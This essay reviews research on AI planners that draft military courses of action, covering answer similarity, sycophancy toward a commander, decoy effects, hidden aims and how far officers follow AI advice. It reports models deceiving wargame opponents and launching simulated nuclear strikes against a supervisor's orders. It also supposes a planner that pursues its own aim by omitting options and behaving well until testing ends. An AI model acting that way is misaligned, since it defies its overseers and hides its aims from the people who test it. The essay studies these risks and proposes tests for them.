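*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that much of this similarity came from the earlier study's method, which compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Any two plans for crossing a river will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer to an unrelated prompt. Some extra similarity remained under a more demanding comparison, and the 2026 paper leaves open whether the "hivemind"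 is real.

The AI-drafted options for the river division should be compared with those of human staffs given the same mission. With two floating bridges and one deadline, the division has few good plans to choose from, so ten human staffs might all propose *North* as well.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with American MBA students, giving the models the same briefings and lists of actions that the students had used in four crisis exercises. The models agreed with each other at 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the students' decisions lowered this to 0.39.

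The small drop may understate how much the students differed from the models, because only 6 of the 21 possible pairs among six models and one set of human decisions include the humans. If the score were a simple average over pairs, agreement between a model and the students would be about 0.34. The difference is still modest, and students playing a country in class are a poor substitute for a division staff.

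How similar the models' answers are also depends on the question. When Jensen and colleagues compared their eight models in pairs, 27 of the 28 pairs gave significantly different patterns of answers about escalation. No pair differed significantly on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was no.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked several models open questions about a war as it unfolded, and none predicted a world war. A commander can't tell from such agreement alone whether the models share a blind spot or are giving a sensible answer.

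Similarity among the options in one set is a more immediate problem, because the staff is supposed to drop options that aren't distinguishable. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) found a similar problem when models suggested edits to a text. Their suggestions tended to be alike and were often superficial unless the models were required to vary them. With that requirement, the suggestions were more varied than those of human editors on most measures. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a change of prompt reliably made answers more diverse.

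So an operator can probably get more variety by asking for it. Running the same prompt again is a poor substitute. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, adapted a Palantir product to draft courses of action for battalions. It produced effective plans for some scenarios, but its outputs were inconsistent. Such inconsistency doesn't guarantee variety, since two plans can differ in their timings and the size of the reserve and both still be versions of *North*.

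### When the options follow the guidance

A planner should follow the commander's guidance, so if the commander won't accept more than two hundred casualties, the options should reflect that limit. But the software shouldn't report weaker defenders on the highway just because he mentioned that he likes *North*. AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

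Experiments that test this on military planners are hard to find, but several experiments on models show how much a few words can change their choices. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) partly repeated Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model, Mistral 7B. They added fewer than 50 words to the original prompt of about 1,800. Asking the model to think about balancing its objectives against the risk of an unwanted enemy response cut the average escalation score by 28 per cent, and asking it to think about de-escalation cut the score by 57 per cent.

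Elbaum and Panter find this reassuring because officers with no technical training can restrain a model that escalates too much. That control is useful, but it would also let a commander who wants a cautious or aggressive plan get one without learning whether the facts support it.

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models play 3,604 games simulating the dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back near its usual level. These results are weaker evidence of deference, because a threat of coercion is also a fact about the situation that a good adviser should respond to.

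Jensen and colleagues added sentences to the prompt saying that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This significantly raised the share of nuclear recommendations for only three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points, and made no clear difference for the other five.

An AI planner that defers to the general would do most harm by making him too confident. Suppose he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that *North* is the better of two crossings, and the planner recommends *North*. If the planner judges independently and picks the better crossing four times out of five, he should raise his estimate to about 86 per cent. If it repeats his preference half the time and judges independently the other half, he should raise it only to about 69 per cent. If it always repeats his preference, he should stay at 60 per cent.

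When the planner that echoes the general half the time recommends *South*, its recommendation is as informative as the independent planner's, because it never recommends *South* when it is echoing him. In both cases, he should put the chance that *South* is better at about 73 per cent. He therefore has more reason to trust the software when it disagrees with him than when it agrees.

A staff could measure deference directly by giving the planner the same facts three times, saying once that the general prefers *North*, once that he prefers *South*, and once nothing about his preference. It would repeat each version enough times to separate the effect from chance. The recommendation might reasonably change a little, since a general's preference can contain information, but the estimated number of enemy battalions at the highway should stay the same.

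A language model has only the documents and guidance it receives, and the commander's guidance may be the clearest sign in the prompt of what a good answer looks like. Human staffs defer too, and Bundy's group may have anticipated what Johnson wanted, but a staff officer who has walked the river bank has some reason to object when the general is wrong.

### Weak options and decoys

Language models learned to write staff papers from examples written by people, and Kissinger complained that officials filled such papers with straw men. A model asked for three courses of action might therefore place one serious plan between two weak ones, even if nobody asked for that or meant to mislead the commander.

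The crisis experiments can't settle whether this happens, because the researchers supplied the options. To test it, researchers could ask a model for three options in each of many scenarios, and separately ask it many times for a single best plan. Experienced planners would then grade all the plans without knowing which request produced each one. If the second and third plans in a set were much worse than typical single plans, the model would be adding weak options just to reach three. The researchers should also check whether the best plan usually appears in the middle.

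Jensen and colleagues reran some prompts with an added "None of the above" choice, which the models chose in 40 of 136 answers. These answers tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them rather than propose something entirely new. All 14 rejections in the arms-control scenarios proposed conditional cooperation. A model with this tendency might offer the general a compromise between *North* and *South*, which could be useful or could split a division that has only two bridges.

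Models also seem to shift towards a middle option when they are given one. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark from the same think tank and company, tested seven models from 2024. When the models had to choose between intervening and staying out, most recommendations were to intervene. When they could also choose a limited intervention, every model chose the strong version less often.

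This may not be the compromise effect. A model that favoured limited action all along would still have had to pick an extreme when the list had nothing else. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep one option the same and change the extremes on either side of it, as Simonson did with calculators.

The evidence on decoys is more direct, but it is old, and current models may do better or worse. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted Huber and colleagues' experiment for language models. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between job candidates, then added a decoy candidate who was worse than one of them. Both models showed the attraction effect, although it depended on the occupation and on how the decoy compared with the others. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of the compromise effect.

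If models still have this weakness, it matters most where one system both writes the options and ranks them, as Park and colleagues propose. The software could add *Ferry* to fill a third slot and then rank *South* higher because *Ferry* is on the list. The order of the options can also matter. Jensen and colleagues' arms-control scenarios listed two possible answers in random order, and Llama 4 chose the second 65 per cent of the time. The effect was small for all eight models in the escalation scenarios.

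The staff can easily check for both problems. It can have the software rank *North* and *South* without *Ferry*, then shuffle the order and rank them again. If the winner changes, the general should know that before he hears the recommendation.

### A planner with aims of its own

The leanings described so far don't involve the software pursuing a goal. A more worrying possibility is that training gives a model a goal its users don't share, such as finishing missions quickly regardless of losses, and that the model shapes the options to serve that goal.

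Agenda control would make this possible without any false statements. A planner that favoured a large force would only have to leave out any sound plan for a small one. Other officers on a human staff might notice the gap and mention it. An AI planner may write the options, explain why they pass the screening criteria and recommend one, leaving fewer people who could notice.

The models in Payne's games misled their opponents. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but once the fighting reached nuclear levels, it usually went further than it had announced. However, the rules had each model make a public announcement and choose a private action every turn, and deceiving an enemy can be good strategy. The games show that a model can plan a deception, but they don't show that it would deceive its own commander.

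*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Those models disobeyed openly, but a commander might never notice that an option was missing from an AI-drafted list.

Tests of COA-GPT, the DASH tools and Schroder and colleagues' planner found errors, heavy losses and inconsistent outputs, but did not find a planner skewing its options to serve its own aim. That is only weak reassurance, because the tests measured whether the plans worked. To look for a hidden aim, testers would have to compare the planner's options with a set prepared independently by people or other software, over many missions, and see whether the planner kept leaving out the same kind of plan. Even this comparison might miss a hidden aim if the model could tell a test from a real operation.

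An unintended bias could leave out the same options from the slide as a deliberate aim would, but it is easier to fix. Developers can measure a bias and train the model to reduce it, while a model protecting an aim might behave well until testing was over.

### Options without a service behind them

There is a good case that software could widen the commander's choice, because it can keep generating alternatives long after a tired staff would have stopped. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025), from Sweden's defence research agency, proposes a method for a mechanised battalion already in combat. The method starts with a few courses of action, generates thousands of alternative actions, and searches for combinations with better expected results against the enemy's current position. It produces new courses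 of action as the battle changes.

Software also has no budget or promotion at stake, so it has no reason of its own to add targets to please another service, as the Air Force did in its plan for Cuba. It could present a naval option beside an air option without first negotiating over command.

A military service's interests can still influence AI-drafted options through the source materials. Schubert and colleagues take their estimates of battle results and rates of advance from field manuals. If a manual overrates armour, thousands of options based on it will too. The service also usually buys the AI planner, writes its prompts and decides which documents it can search.

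Rival services favor different options, so a president who hears the Air Force and the Navy disagree knows to ask why. If both services draft their options with the same AI model, those options may lean the same way, and the president may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

Headquarters could restore some of the disagreement by using models that differ on escalation, as many do. Staffs would have to test each new version themselves, because past results are a poor guide. In the 2025 benchmark, models recommended force more readily to the United States and Britain than to Russia and China. In the 2026 benchmark, models advised the United States less often than any other country to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Both results may be right, since the benchmarks tested different models and different kinds of force, but a staff in Washington that relied on the first result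 would have wrongly predicted the second.

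## Whether commanders follow AI-drafted options more than a staff's

An AI planner may favour forceful options or leave out a good one, but this affects the battle only if a commander acts on what it offers. The general of the river division might ignore a recommendation from software that he would have accepted from his operations officer. He might also accept it more readily, because the software can produce an answer to every question and the operations officer has been up all night. Researchers could measure whether an AI planner steers commanders more than a staff does, less, or about as much. No one appears to have done so with commanders choosing between whole courses of action, but several experiments are similar enough to be useful.

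### A test for steering power

Suppose researchers brief several hundred officers on the river crossing, giving them all the same facts, options and scores. They tell half of the officers that a staff prepared the briefing and the other half that an AI planner did. In each half, some officers get a recommendation for *North* and others get one for *South*.

If 40 per cent choose *South* when the staff recommends *North*, and 60 per cent choose it when the staff recommends *South*, the staff's recommendation has a steering power of 20 points. The AI planner inherits that power if switching its recommendation also moves the choice by 20 points. It amplifies the power if the choice moves more, and weakens it if the choice moves less. These are some possible results:

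| Source and result | Choose *South* when told *North* is better | Choose *South* when told *South* is better | Steering power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| AI planner, inherited | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| AI planner, inherited, but *South* less popular | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| AI planner, amplified | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| AI planner, weakened | 45% | 55% | 10 points |

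Comparing how often officers approve one plan doesn't show whether they follow AI recommendations more than a staff's. They might choose *South* less often whenever AI is involved, perhaps because they doubt that software understands bad roads, and still follow its recommendation as much as a staff's. Researchers could apply the same test to the set of options by adding *Ferry* or removing *South*, both when the options are attributed to AI and when they are attributed to a staff, and measuring how much officers' choices change each time.

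With 100 officers in each of the test's four groups, chance alone could make the AI planner's influence look up to 20 percentage points stronger or weaker than the staff's. Reducing that margin to 5 points would require more than 6,000 officers in total, unless each made many choices.

Keeping the briefing the same also means the test measures only how officers react to its source. In practice, an AI planner and a staff would write different briefings. A general who trusted both equally might still choose differently because the AI missed an option that the staff would have found.

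### The same advice from an analyst or an AI

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, came closest to this test, though with a much simpler decision. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, saw pictures of ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from each one's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After most answers they received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained.

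The cadets switched their answers at a rate of 6.5 per cent with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice, which was not a statistically significant difference. The paper also gives an overall switching rate of 14 per cent after advice, so these two figures are probably shares of all the tasks. If so, both should be roughly doubled, which still leaves a gap of only about a point. The description of the adviser's testing had a much larger effect, with cadets switching at a rate of 8.5 per cent when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing.

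On this evidence, AI has roughly as much influence as a human adviser. Some of that influence comes from an on-screen description of the software as "extensively tested", which the company selling it may well have written.

However, each picture had a correct answer, while the choice between *North* and *South* depends partly on how many casualties the general will accept. As in the earlier advice experiments, the cadets had also committed to an answer beforehand.

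Kahn and colleagues also looked for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. They compared the cadets with 702 young people who had attended university, taken from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) had reported that, in that survey, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

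Cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time when the AI's advice was wrong and they could have checked it, compared with 18 per cent for the young civilians. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how well people had done in practice rounds. West Point's training may explain the difference, but the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove the cause.

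They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of cases, about as often as the civilians. This figure is probably much too high, so it isn't strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is good. It is meant to cover only cases in which the AI contradicted a cadet's first answer, but it includes 516 of about 524 cases with AI advice on the easier tasks (236 cadets with five tasks each, four-ninths of them with AI advice). It therefore seems to include cadets who had the right answer from the start and kept it.

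### When officers distrust AI

The best evidence that a recommendation carries less weight when it comes from AI is from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), by one of the researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike was likely to harm many civilians. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias.

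This is a large study of the right kind of people, and it counts against the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But it covers only single strikes, and a lower approval rate isn't quite the same as less influence over decisions. To measure influence, researchers would also need to see how far approvals fell when each source advised against the same strikes.

People may also be more careful when they know researchers are watching. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, and pointed to reports that Israeli operators in Gaza had approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hasty approvals were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders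 had decided to accept. If they are right, the rule commanders set mattered more than how much each operator trusted the software.

Senior American officers are also selective about AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges read descriptions of AI systems whose features varied at random. They trusted AI more when it was precise, served a non-lethal purpose, left people some control and came under international oversight. Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. But he asked officers what they would trust, which may differ from what they would do with brigades waiting for orders.

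The disappearing gap in the Israeli experiments matters for AI planners because a language model can supply as much detail as anyone asks for. AI is also good at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The people in that study weren't choosing between military plans, and donors don't have to justify their decisions to a superior officer.

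There is reasonable evidence that a good explanation can make an AI recommendation as likely to be followed as a human one, but little evidence that it can make officers favor the AI's. The effect also depends on whether the software makes a case for one option or for all of them. A fluent case for *South* alone should make the general more likely to choose it. If *North*, *South* and *Ferry* all come with equally fluent cases, he can't tell from the writing which plan is best, whereas a captain's struggle to defend *Ferry* would have given him some evidence that the plan was weak.

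An explanation should also help officers reject bad plans. Researchers could test this by attaching equally detailed explanations to recommendations they know are wrong. If officers approve those more often too, the explanations are only making officers more likely to agree.

### Options that never appear

War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander gives too much weight to one of several visible options, from cases in which "options never appear at all". The second problem is agenda control. Distrust of the AI can protect a commander from automation bias, but it protects him from agenda control only if it leads him to ask for more options.

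Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 crisis exercise at the US Army War College in which student strategists used an AI tool while working out a response to an imagined Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the software's first recommendation, so they clearly hadn't deferred to it about force. But neither the students nor the software mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have considered.

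The facilitator had noticed that students often forgot Taiwan once it was no longer prominent in the news, so the software didn't cause this omission. But it didn't correct it either, and if the students had taken its failure to mention Taiwan as confirmation, they would have been more confident in an incomplete answer. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI, by design, can't come up with considerations that lack a precedent, but one exercise with one tool is too little evidence to establish that.

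Shared software could also let an omission pass through more levels of review. Suppose a division's staff and a corps staff that checks its plan independently would each miss a good option 10% of the time. Both would miss it only 1% of the time. If both relied completely on the same AI planner, that could rise to 10%. Fewer people would then catch the software's mistakes, even if no commander followed it more closely than he follows his staff. This argument depends on how similar the software's outputs are, which is still uncertain.

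An organisation can also act on something that its members privately distrust. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) recalls the body count, the number of enemy dead that the Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam. A later study found that only 2 per cent of American commanders considered it an effective measure. Units inflated the count anyway, because their superiors wanted high numbers. If a headquarters requires its staff to start from the AI planner's top three options, those options will shape the decision whether or not anyone trusts them.

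American policy does little to address this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy covers weapons but not software that presents commanders with ranked courses of action.

### Time to question the options

Speed is the most common reason to expect AI to steer commanders more than a staff does. If options arrive faster than anyone can examine them, commanders may approve them without much thought. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets a year and an AI system that produces fifty a day. An officer reviewing all fifty in a ten-hour shift would have twelve minutes for each. He presents this part of his argument as theory, and he worries that armies will attack more of what the law allows.

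The experimental evidence on time pressure suggests the opposite, but it is weak. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of the simulation company CAE, none with military experience, to protect a secure site in the company's GESI simulator. The participants had a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. They faced five threats in ten minutes in quiet runs and fourteen in busy runs. In half the runs, an assistant built on OpenAI's models suggested what to do next and answered questions.

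The assistant didn't help participants resolve more threats. In the busy runs, they resolved about 41 per cent of threats with it and 42 per cent without it, and investigated 67 per cent with it and 84 per cent without it. They spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text, which left less time for watching the site. Their trust in the assistant fell from 70 points in the quiet runs to 52.5 in the busy ones.

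Participants under time pressure in one study trusted the software less, perhaps because they had no time to read its output. Price and colleagues didn't report how often participants followed its suggestions, so the study can't show whether the software had less influence as trust fell. The participants were also novices using an unpolished system. Still, the study suggests that time pressure increases an AI planner's influence only if its output is quick to take in, such as a ranked list with one option highlighted.

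The assistant also set the overall plan at the start of each run. One model wrote a full course of action, which participants never saw directly, and a second model derived the next step from it. Participants could question that step, but they had no other plan to compare it with.

AI can also give a commander more time to question a plan. According to the Modern War Institute, the brigade at Fort Polk that built its courses of action by hand sent out a usable first warning order within an hour of receiving its own orders, and its officers used the time they saved to think about the fight. If software cuts the river division's planning from 22 hours to four, the general could spend some of the other 18 testing the options, but corps headquarters could move the deadline forward instead.

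The best argument that commanders will follow AI-drafted options less than a staff's is that AI can produce another set within minutes, so a commander loses little by rejecting the first. Suppose a commander wants to send 20,000 troops but would accept up to 40,000 rather than send nobody. If he can quickly get a workable plan for 17,000, he will accept no more than 23,000, since both are 3,000 away from what he wants.

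That follows from the same assumptions as before, but it works only if the general asks. In the GESI study, people typed about one substantive question per run, although they had no limit. The general also needs some idea of what to ask for. Unless the software can wargame the new plan properly, he still has to choose between a tested option and an untested one.

A commander could also have the staff change the criteria weights while he watches, which should reduce the influence of whoever chose the original ones. But an officer who has rehearsed the demonstration can suggest changes that keep his preferred option ranked first. Experiments that test this method with AI-drafted options are hard to find.

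### Expertise and disagreement

Officers seem to rely on AI most in the fields they know least. During the 2024–25 academic year, a small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model in four planning exercises. Chapa and Cantu, a teacher and a graduate of the college, report in *Human-Machine Planning* (2025) that an Army artillery officer was much keener to use it when he was playing a supply or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, where many students worked in their own fields, users often found that its answers repeated what they already knew.

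The students also used it most during mission analysis and less as planning went on. They tended to settle questions by talking to each other. This fits the idea that a working group of experts limits the influence of software. But Chapa and Cantu measured how often students used the tool, partly through surveys, and not how much it changed their plans. Even software used only for mission analysis can cause a staff to miss an option.

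Chapa and Cantu want planning teams to consult AI at fixed checkpoints, including the comparison of courses of action. They reasonably argue that a tool is useless if nobody opens it. But a required checkpoint would also increase the software's influence when the staff decides what to recommend.

A second War College exercise shows that a group can recognise a bad AI plan and still struggle to abandon it. On 18 July 2025, Wilcox and Metcalf watched a team in a Pacific war game ask an AI tool for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this about half an hour into play, but one member still replied, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

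Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and it has no comparison group. A team might have stuck with a flawed plan from a confident colonel just as long. But the evidence bears on the argument that AI planners remove the dissenting sections of a staff. Here the dissenters were still present, and they noticed that there weren't enough trucks. A headquarters that had replaced its supply section with software would have had fewer people likely to notice the shortage.

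The exercises also suggest that people follow an AI's advice more when they see it before forming their own answer. The West Point cadets answered before seeing the AI's advice and rarely changed their minds, while the War College team saw the AI's plan first and built on it. The tasks were so different that this is only a guess, but it fits Wilcox and Metcalf's advice that planners should think about a problem before they give it to the software.

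They also worry that officers who routinely hand planning to AI will lose the skill to do it themselves. The software's influence over commanders would then slowly grow, because a commander would no longer have a captain who could sketch a fourth crossing. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a related fear that soldiers will take less care over decisions when they can blame a machine for the result. Both effects are plausible, but they would build up over years of use, and the experiments lasted minutes or days. For now, expertise is a reason to expect AI to steer experienced staffs less, but this should be checked over time in case they lose that expertise.

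### When the staff chooses from AI drafts

In many headquarters, AI software will draft a long list of options, the staff will pick three and recommend one, and the operations officer will brief them to the general as usual. The general therefore won't be choosing between a staff's options and an AI planner's. US Space Command already does something similar for its campaign plans.

When the staff chooses which AI-drafted options the commander sees, it keeps most of its influence over the decision and may gain some, because it has many more drafts to choose from. It can also cite the software when the output supports its recommendation and leave it out otherwise.

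The software's influence may also be harder to notice when the operations officer presents an AI-drafted plan as the staff's own. The Israeli participants were more cautious about information from software than from human officers, but a general who doesn't know that software drafted the plan has no reason for that extra caution. This is an inference from experiments in which people knew the source. Researchers could test it by having a staff brief the same AI-drafted options to different commanders, telling only some of them about the software, and comparing both groups with commanders who read the options directly on a screen.

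Agreement between the staff and the software can also mislead the general, because the briefing slide would look the same whether or not the staff judged for itself. Suppose he has no view of his own, and the AI planner and the staff would each pick the better crossing four times out of five if they worked separately. If they do work separately and both recommend *North*, he can be 94 per cent confident in it. If the staff adopted the software's answer, its agreement adds nothing and he should be only 80 per cent confident. If the staff adopts the answer half the time and judges for itself the other half, he should be about 86 per cent confident.

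A staff that does its own thinking can correct the software, as the section chiefs at Fort Polk did. Officers from their brigade now recommend that units name the person who validates each kind of product and forbid AI from choosing the decisive operation. The ban leaves the staff in control of the main idea, which is safer for the general only if he trusts the staff's judgement more than the software's.

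People named to check a draft are better at catching wrong travel times than missing plans, because they can check only what the draft contains. To find out what is missing, the staff would have to sketch a few crossings of its own before opening the software, and keep the sketches. The general could then ask which of the three options the staff had thought of before using the software, and what happened to its other sketches.
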